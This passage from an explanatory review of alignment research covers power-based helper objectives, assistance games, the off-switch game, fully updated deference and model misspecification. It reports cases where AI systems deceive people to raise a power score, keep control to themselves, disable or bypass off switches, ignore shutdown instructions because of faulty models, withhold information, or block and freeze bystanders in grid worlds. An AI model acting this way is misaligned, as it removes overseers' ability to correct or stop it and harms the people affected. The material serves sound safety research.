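The 2025 paper includes one simulation, in a small gridworld. A person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that she cannot open. The robot doesn't know which square she wants to reach, so its list of possible goals contains every open square. It learns a model of how she would move towards each square, and then learns which of its own actions would increase her power.

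In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. Its reward had no term for the key or the door, but unlocking the door raised the reward because she could then reach many more squares.

The test shows that a robot can learn from this reward in a simple case, but it gives little evidence about whether the measure is better than others. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already used simpler measures of choice to train helpers to open a door without knowing the other agent's goal. The grid also had only one person in it, so the robot never had to weigh her power against anyone else's. The results on menus, confirmations, commitments and buttons come from calculations, and the 2026 paper leaves further tests to later work.

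### False beliefs and wishful thinking

Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might deceive people. In one of their examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate, and the choices determine each person's chance of attaining a goal:

| Choices | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
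| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by cooperating if the other doesn't, and by not cooperating if the other does. If each knows what the other will do, exactly one of them cooperates, and with ξ = 1 and ζ = 2 their combined power P is −3.3 bits. If the robot convinces each of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and P rises to −1.8 bits. The robot therefore gains by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for gaps between what people expect each other to do and what they will do.

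The robot might also gain power faster than the people it helps. Suppose it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would delay the next box. Its own power isn't part of the objective, so nothing discourages this. If it has to use its own switches to open the next box, it will. If it chooses softly among actions, it will sometimes take an inferior one, and might flip a switch that causes a disaster.

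The objective can also make a robot paternalistic, because it rewards protecting people's future power. In another example, a person could take a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she could otherwise attain about 100 goals, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would give her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step was below about one in a million.

These calculations depend on the robot's model of people and the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that wrongly believes a short student can reach the top shelf will overestimate her power and leave the salt where it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot with such an objective can exploit the choice of which goals to count. They don't claim that goal-based power is a safe objective by itself.

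Nobody has yet tested the approach in a large environment with real people. Heitzig and Potham call for such tests, and for independent researchers to look for ways the whole system, including the training of its world model, could fail.

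## Assistance games and the off switch

Unlike Heitzig and Potham's robot, the machine in an *assistance game* tries to find out what a person wants. Its only objective is to serve her goals, but it starts out unsure what they are and treats her behaviour as evidence about them. The best-known result about such machines concerns the person's option to switch the machine off. The same reasoning shows when a machine should keep other options open.

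### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the framework as a game between a person and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the actions change the state
- a set of possible *reward parameters*, where each parameter θ describes something the person might want
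- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and which both players receive
- a *prior*, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has acted
- a discount factor

The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior over θ and see each other's actions. The robot doesn't take on the person's tastes. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

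Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can play optimally if the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its current belief about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses almost the same definition and points out that this belief also matters to the person. Her best action depends on the robot's belief as well as on what she wants, because that belief affects what the robot will do next.

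This gives her a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 and starts out considering every value for a paperclip between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that a paperclip is worth more than 0.5 to her, guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but a robot that reads this as near indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

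### Why an uncertain machine leaves the switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the framework to a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth $U$
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
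- announce the action and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch the robot off

A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore produces $U$ or 0, whichever is greater, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0 whatever $U$ turns out to be, so its average is at least the average of $U$ and at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks positive and negative values of $U$ are both possible.

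Suppose a robot tidying a desk is about to shred a stack of old drafts. Shredding is worth 10 if the owner has finished with them and −20 if she still needs them.

| Chance that she has finished with them | Her mistakes | Shred at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 99% | None | 9.7 | 0 | **9.9** |
| 99% | 5% of the time | **9.7** | 0 | 9.4 |

In the first row, shredding at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner allows the shredding in the good case and stops it in the bad one. In the second row, the robot is nearly sure that shredding is fine, but waiting still gains 0.2 points because the owner prevents a loss of 20 in one case out of a hundred.

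The robot benefits from waiting only because her decision depends on $U$. If a coin flip decided whether the robot went ahead, then in the second row waiting would be worth half of 9.7, or 4.85, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that might be struck by lightning. Lightning carries no information about whether the robot's plan is good, so the robot has an incentive to protect itself.

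### When the person makes mistakes

In the third row, the owner makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, which is less than the 9.7 from acting without waiting, so the robot bypasses her. In 100 such cases, she would prevent about one harmful shredding and wrongly stop about five harmless ones. At 99% confidence, the robot waits only if her error rate is below about 2%, but at 60% confidence it would wait even if she were wrong 40% of the time.

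A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong.

They also analyse a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. She allows an action worth $U$ with probability

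$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but allows an action worth −20 only about 2% of the time. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gains from waiting when

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;>\; |\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her decision responds to $U$, and a *correction* is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. If her decisions are nearly random (β = 10) and the robot expects the action to be worth 1, it waits only if the standard deviation of its belief about the action's value is above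 about 4.5.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and this particular model of error. It shows that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Waiting also takes the owner's time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original model includes no penalty for asking for her feedback. If interrupting her subtracts more than 0.2 points, the robot in the second row shreds the drafts without asking, even though she never makes mistakes. In the first row, asking is worthwhile for any penalty below 6 points.

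Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that serves customers who give it noisy information about what they want. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than that gave it a stronger incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that knows nothing about a customer's wishes can't tell which action to suggest.

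### Keeping other choices open

The off switch keeps two courses of action available until the person decides between them. The same reasoning applies to a larger set. Let $A$ be the set of things the robot could still do, and let $o$ be whatever it might observe before it has to choose. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_{x \in A}\, \mathbb{E}[U(x) \mid o]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{x \in A}\, \mathbb{E}[U(x)]$$

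The left side is the value of keeping $A$ open until the observation arrives, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The difference, called the *value of information*, is zero if no possible observation would change the choice. The formula resembles Kreps's measure of flexibility, with the robot's possible observations in place of a person's possible tastes.

Rohin Shah and colleagues described a robot in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, and doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. It makes the dough, which all three pies need, and leaves the fillings alone until it can ask her. If it can't expect an answer in time, it makes its best guess.

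Suppose the three pies are equally likely to be the right one, the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one is worth 0, and waiting subtracts 1. Choosing a filling now is worth 3. If she comes back in time with probability $q$, waiting is worth $9q + 3(1-q) - 1$, or $2 + 6q$. The robot therefore waits if $q$ is above 1/6. If she will certainly not come back in time, waiting is worth only 2, so the robot has no reason to save the other fillings.

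A machine that first learned a person's goals and then acted on them could not do this, because it would have to ask before starting the dough. Garber and colleagues summarise Shah's case for assistance games similarly, saying that these games combine learning and acting in a single policy.

If the person will choose the filling herself, her choice will depend on what she wants, so the three fillings keep their value even if the robot never finds out which one she used. For the same reason, an assistant should leave the salt where she can reach it. In an assistance game, options therefore have value as long as somebody who knows the goal may still answer a question or make a choice. Once nobody will do either, the robot should use whatever serves its best guess about the goal.

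### A building assistant in Minecraft

The experiments in *AssistanceZero* use a much larger assistance game than the small kitchens used before. An assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The pair gains 1 point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses 1 for each placed or broken incorrectly.

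A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. *AssistanceZero* instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves. Its assistant built 27% of the house when working with a simulated person, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Study participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

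Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles making the dough first. Once the person had outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

Neither behaviour shows that the assistant keeps options open, and the paper doesn't report a test of this. The assistant has little reason to do so in this game, because mistakes are easy to undo. The pair lose a point for a misplaced block but regain it by breaking the block, so the mistake only wastes time. A better test would include irreversible mistakes, such as using up the only glass available for a window.

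To make learning easier, the researchers also trained some assistants only on the points from their own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might have an incentive to limit the person's options by stopping her from building, so that it could place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, a block earns the same points whoever places it, so the assistant gains nothing by stopping her.

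In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint policies would have earned, and give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

### The difference from a fixed penalty

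When a robot in an assistance game can learn nothing more, it does best by maximising the average reward under its current belief, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show for the last phase of the office-supplies example. Suppose the reward consists of the robot's task reward $r_1$ and the return $V$ that another person will get from the state $s'$ that the robot leaves behind. When the robot finishes, it then maximises

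$$r_1 + \gamma \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

This has the same form as the expected-return term of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, with both caring coefficients set to 1 and the robot's belief as the goal distribution. The two approaches differ only when the robot might still learn something.

For example, a robot cooks for two residents and counts their points equally. Using the last egg in a cake is worth 3 points to the first resident. There is a 20% chance that the second resident wants an omelette, which would be worth 10 points to her, so leaving the egg for her is worth 2 points on average. A robot playing an assistance game and a robot with a fixed penalty would both use the egg. Suppose, though, that she will be home in a few minutes and the robot can ask her, but the delay loses 0.5 points. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.9 points, so the robot playing an assistance game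 waits. The robot with a fixed penalty still uses the egg, because it keeps its weights at 20% and 80% and doesn't account for what she might answer.

Penalties based on lost abilities can make the opposite mistake and protect options that the evidence gives little reason to keep. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) tested this in another toy kitchen. One reward function, written by hand, gave cake a value of 1. Another, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, gave it about 0.1. One method combined the two into a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that the person dislikes cakes. A robot that used this belief with attainable utility preservation refused to bake so that it could still serve someone who dislikes cakes.

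The paper counts this as a failure, since both sources favoured cake. A robot that maximised average reward would have baked, because the mean is positive. The penalty protects options even when the robot has no prospect of new information. That is wasteful if the robot's belief is accurate, but it would have been useful here if both sources had been wrong.

### People the machine does not serve

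A standard assistance game has one person in it. If a landlord owns the robot, its reward represents the landlord's goals, and a student's options count only as far as the landlord cares about them. The off-switch argument doesn't protect the student either. The robot learns what she wants when she tries to stop it, but it has a reason to comply only if her attempt is evidence about what the landlord wants.

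Adding her to the people whom the robot serves would fix this, but when a robot serves several people with different goals, they may gain by misleading it. In one game studied in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), each person first chooses among some options herself, and the robot then picks options to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. A student who wants the robot to buy a certain kind of coffee could drink it at every opportunity to make her preference look stronger than it is.

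Pretending means she has to drink coffee when she would rather have tea. Fickinger and colleagues examine how much sacrifices like this reduce the incentive to mislead. Someone who shares a single goal with the robot has no reason to deceive it about that goal. This is one of the framework's main attractions, and adding more people weakens it.

### Once the machine is confident

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, argue that uncertainty can't keep a machine obedient for long. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that designers have made uncertain about its goal and told to accept shutdown because people know more about that goal than it does. Such an AI could do even better by watching people until it had learned everything it could about the goal, and it would then have no further reason to defer to them.

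Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell (the best-known advocate of assistance games) and their colleagues had argued that a robot doesn't need to be very uncertain to have reason to defer to a person. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting, even if the robot is "highly confident" that its action is good. If the robot in the shredding example is 99.9% sure, waiting is worth 9.99 and acting is worth 9.97. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot's confidence grows.

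This answer depends on the person never making mistakes. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot bypasses her as soon as its confidence exceeds about 97.4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about her preferences is willing to wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. Even then, it gains nothing by waiting, because it already knows what she will decide.

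Their paper also mentions a limitation similar to Arbital's objection. In the model, the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision about the switch. If it has another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the owner has finished with the drafts, and reading her emails would let it judge this with 99% accuracy. Letting her decide, with her 5% error rate, is worth 5.3. Reading the emails and deciding alone is worth about 5.9.

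If the robot's confidence is justified, the owner is better off on average when it acts without waiting for her approval. At a true 99%, she gets 9.7 instead of 9.4. But if the robot estimates 99% when the right figure is 80%, acting is worth 4 to her and waiting is worth 7.4. The objection is strongest in this case, because the off switch is most useful when the robot is overconfident, but its overconfidence leads it to act before she can use the switch.

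*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay about the dispute between the institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to let people choose the colour but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips. Its prior wrongly leaves out the possibility that people don't want paperclips at all.

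### When each side knows something different

A person may also need to stop a robot that understands her preferences perfectly, because she knows a fact that it doesn't. In the original off-switch game, she knows everything that matters to the decision. Garber and colleagues study what happens when the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. They still assume that there is only one decision, that consulting the person doesn't lower the payoff, that she is rational, and that she and the robot share the same payoff.

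In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but her AI assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. She can't see the code. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

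| Her computer | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code it has, so her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code gains 3 on one version and loses only 1 on the other. When the assistant waits, she knows the code is modern, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. Here, a rational person and an assistant with exactly her interests therefore do best when the assistant sometimes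 acts without consulting her.

The extremes are simpler. If the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without losing anything. If the AI knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer. It seems to follow that telling her more should make the AI defer more, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two kinds of code:

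| Her computer | Running code A | Running code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to wait with either code. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run code A at once and wait only with code B. She can then infer from the wait that the code is B, so she can refuse on 1.0 and agree on the other two versions, which raises the average to 4/3. If the assistant always waited, the average would be only 7/6, even with her seeing the full number.

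Letting the two talk doesn't reliably help. If the AI can tell her everything it has seen, it can always defer to her without making the outcome worse. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. If she doesn't consider what the AI's decision to wait implies, the pair can also do worse when she knows more, which could give the AI a reason to keep information from her.

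Garber and colleagues don't know how often such examples arise in practice. They also raise the concern that the result may be harmful even though the assistant maximises the person's own payoff, because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. In the file example, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0 without giving her a chance to refuse, and she loses 1 point. If she values having the final say, the designer has to add that to the payoff or require the assistant to wait, which would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

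## What happens when the model of other people is wrong

All the methods described so far depend on a model of other people, and most of the experiments gave the acting agent a correct one. For example, the model used by the robot in the Peanut kitchen included the next student's allergy. Outside a test, a designer may leave someone out of the model, misjudge what people can do or guess their goals badly. Helpers that make no guess about goals can also go wrong, for instance when they serve one person and someone else is in the way.

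### A helper that blocks the hallway

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid to study this. Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant is rewarded only for increasing the user's options and doesn't know either person's goal. In the main tests, both people want to reach the same star. They can stand on it at the same time and each earns a separate reward, so one can succeed without the other losing. Neither person can move boxes or walk through the other, and the user starts trapped in a corner.

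In one of the four main grids, the assistant walks around and can push or pull adjacent boxes. In another, it can only push them. In the other two, it has no body and can move any box, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for four steps. The researchers trained assistants with four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, a simpler stand-in for it, and the discrete and entropic choice of Franzmeyer and colleagues. The assistant significantly reduced the bystander's empowerment in every grid, whichever measure it was trained with.

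In the push-and-pull grid, the assistant shut the bystander in by pushing a box into a hallway, and never pulled the box back. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside. In the grid with the freeze action, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on. Its reward didn't include the bystander, but people in these grids block each other's way, so a bystander who can't move probably leaves the user freer.

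To analyse such cases, let $Q_U(s,a)$ be the future empowerment that the user can expect if the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q_B(s,a)$ be the same for the bystander. Compared with an alternative $a'$, the action is a *local trade-off action* if

$$Q_U(s,a) - Q_U(s,a') \ge \delta_U \quad\text{and}\quad Q_B(s,a') - Q_B(s,a) \ge \delta_B$$

for some positive $\delta_U$ and $\delta_B$. In other words, the user gains and the bystander loses. Closing a hallway is a trade-off action if it increases the user's empowerment and cuts the bystander off from places she could otherwise have reached.

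Let η be how many more trade-off actions the trained assistant takes per run than a reference assistant. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. The bystander then loses at least $\eta\,\delta_B - \varepsilon$, so the assistant is sure to disempower her if $\eta\,\delta_B > \varepsilon$. For example, if the trained assistant closes a hallway 0.8 more times per run than the reference assistant, each closure takes 2 bits from her, and she gains at most 0.5 bits in other ways, she loses at least 1.1 bits. The theorem adds up the harm from trade-off actions but doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to take them.

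Yang and colleagues also made 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid by moving the star and a key that each person has to fetch first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including versions in which the two people had different goals. In the other four, the star was in the hallway. The rate is so high partly because all 110 versions share a floor plan with a narrow hallway, and Yang and colleagues say the effect requires such a bottleneck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a range of 27% to 56%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the layout.

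The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 harmful versions, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and otherwise had no significant effect on it. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to her alone. The sum weights both people equally. A smaller weight on the bystander might prevent much of the harm at little loss to the user, since in at least one grid the assistant could have stepped aside and served the user equally well. That would fit the key experiment of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, where most of the benefit came from giving even a little weight to the second agent.

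### Five kinds of error

The assistant in the hallway could see the bystander, but its objective left her out. A model can also be wrong about what people can do, what they want, how well they choose, or which facts matter. Suppose a hospital robot moves equipment for a nurse and has a penalty for reducing other people's options:

| What is wrong | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A person is missing | The model has no cleaner, so the robot parks a trolley in front of the cleaning cupboard. | Harmful |
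| Abilities | The model assumes that every patient can push a trolley aside, but one has a broken arm. | Harmful |
| Goals | The model treats every corner of the storeroom as somewhere a patient might want to go, so the robot won't store anything there. | Too cautious |
| Rationality | The model treats patients' choices as random, so the robot learns nothing from a patient's daily walk to the window. | Useless |
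| State description | The model has no entry for cables, so the robot leaves one across a doorway. | Harmful |

The effect also depends on the direction of the error. Listing too many goals makes the robot cautious, but if the list omits reaching the garden, the robot may block the garden door. Underestimating someone's abilities can also be harmful. If the robot wrongly believes that a patient can't get to the bathroom even with her walking frame, it counts no loss when it takes the frame away.

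The designer has to make some assumption about people's rationality. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nothing can be learned about a person's reward function without assuming what type of irrationality she exhibits. The patient who walks to the window every day may enjoy the view, or she may dislike it and reliably choose what is worst for her. Her behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

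### How far off the numbers can be

If only the goal distribution is wrong, there is a simple limit on the error in the expected return. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q$ the robot's, and $V_g$ the value of the final state to someone with goal $g$, which lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The *total variation* between the distributions is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |P(g) - Q(g)|$$

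To turn $Q$ into $P$, we have to move a total probability of $d$ from some goals to others. Moving a probability $p$ from one goal to another changes the average value by at most $p\,V_{\max}$, so

$$\Big|\sum_g P(g)\,V_g - \sum_g Q(g)\,V_g\Big| \le d\,V_{\max}$$

In the reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, this limit is multiplied by the discount factor and the caring coefficient.

Suppose the hospital robot can leave its trolley in either of two places, and values range from 0 to 10:

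| Place | Nurse | Patient | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the cupboard | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| By the lift | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot believes the next person to come past has a 50% chance of being the nurse, a 50% chance of being the patient, and no chance of being the cleaner. The true probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, so $d$ is 0.2 and the error can't exceed 2 points. The robot values the cupboard spot at 7, but the true average is 5.6, so the error is 1.4.

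The values of two places can differ by up to $V_{\max}$ in either direction, so the robot's estimate of the gap between them can be off by up to $2d\,V_{\max}$, or 4 points here. If one place leads by more than that, it is the better place despite the error in the goal distribution. The cupboard spot leads by only 2 points, so the robot can't be sure of its choice.

The limit applies to the average, which can hide a large loss for one person. The cleaner gets 0 instead of the 5 points she would have had with the trolley by the lift. The limit is also looser when the stakes are high. If a blocked fire exit makes $V_{\max}$ equal to 100,000, an error of one in 10,000 in the probabilities can change the result by 10 points. The limit covers only mistakes about how likely each goal is. If the robot also misjudges what people can do, and its values are off by up to $e$ points as a result, the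 total error can reach $d\,V_{\max} + e$.

Planning for the worst case doesn't protect the cleaner either, because the worst-case rule considers only value functions with a positive probability, and hers has a probability of zero. Without her, the lowest value is 6 for the cupboard spot and 5 for the spot by the lift, so the robot blocks the cupboard. If her probability were one in a thousand, the lowest value for the cupboard spot would be 0, and the robot would choose the spot by the lift. The rule is therefore very sensitive to whether a person's probability is above zero, but ignores how large it is.

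Evidence can't correct a probability of zero. A robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by how well that possibility explains what it sees, so a prior of zero stays zero. Even if the cleaner tugged at the trolley every morning, a robot that gave cleaners zero probability would have to explain her behaviour as that of an unusual nurse.

### Orders that look like mistakes

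A wrong model also affects how a robot interprets instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who orders a robot to take an action at each step. The robot may disobey. It uses her orders to estimate how much she cares about each of several features of the actions, then takes the action that is best by that estimate. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys.

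If a robot's model of a person's preferences lacks a feature she cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and she may be better off with one that simply follows orders. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the true model, but it still does better than one that simply follows orders.

Suppose a robot can take a patient by three routes, and its model describes them only by length and noise. One route is short and quiet, one is long and noisy, and one is halfway between them on both features. The patient orders the middle route because it passes the garden. Whatever weights the robot puts on length and noise, one of the other routes is at least as good, so it treats her order as a mistake and may take her another way. If the model also included whether a route passes a garden, her order would make sense. Extra features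 help keep the robot obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order as sensible.

Errors about rationality can do less damage. One robot in the study has no prior belief about the weights and uses those that make the person's past orders most likely. If it misjudges how often she makes mistakes, all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. A robot that averages over its beliefs does better with a correct model, but a wrong error rate can mislead it, because the rate determines how strongly her orders change those beliefs. The result for the first robot applies only to one pattern of mistakes, in which worse choices are less likely, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people don't really behave that way.

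They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. With a good enough model, a robot that uses the most likely weights should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

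*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this test can't detect. A robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person always chooses the good one. The robot sees her do exactly what it predicted, concludes that its model is perfect, and then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every instruction to shut down and finds nothing wrong with its predictions.

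### A sign error and an off switch

Carey's main example shows how a small mistake can undo the argument that an uncertain machine leaves its off switch alone. A robot can do a safe job worth 1 point to a person, or a risky one. The risky job is worth 2 points if she has one kind of preference and −50 if she has the other, and both kinds are equally likely. The robot's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error does the risky job whatever she orders and whatever it believes about her preferences.

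She loses 50 points in 5% of cases, which reduces her average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 points in any other case, so her average is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because a robot with the error sees no reason to follow it. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the instruction, she can order the safe job and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. She then gets 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

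This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which she can shut it down. Otherwise, the faulty robot avoids it and the average is negative again. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when its code is correct, which is safe but useless. A reward equal to what it expects from carrying on makes it nearly indifferent. It then keeps the switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids the switch if it could gain a little by doing so, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

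Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose the code in this example is correct, but the prior gives zero probability to the preference that makes the risky job harmful. The robot expects 2 points from the risky job and 1 from the safe one, so it does the risky one. Her orders can't change its decision, and she loses 50 points whenever she has the preference that the designer left out.

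The off-switch theorems remain valid, but they assume the robot's beliefs are correct given what it has seen. Carey argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being error-free, and recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

### When not guessing works better

A robot might do better with no list of goals than with a wrong one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and an assistant can move the blocks. One kind of assistant inferred her goal from her movements. Another knew nothing about her goal and maximised her empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal and the average number of steps she took in those trials.

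| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Considers two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Considers every square | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

Inference was best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was wrong, the inference assistant sometimes put a block on top of the person's real goal. She waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed there until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. The empowerment assistant took longer but always freed her.

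The same thing happened when the assistant considered every square, which seems to contradict Milli and colleagues' finding that it is safer to include too much in the model. The results probably differ because their simulated person keeps giving orders, so a robot with a large model keeps learning. In the grid, the assistant acts on a poor early guess, and doing so can cut off the evidence that would correct it.

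Du and colleagues also tested a version of their method in a game where 20 people tried to land a spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot. The copilot didn't know where the landing site was. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for the players' control over the craft, and 17% of the time without the bonus. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft easy to control but stopped it from landing.

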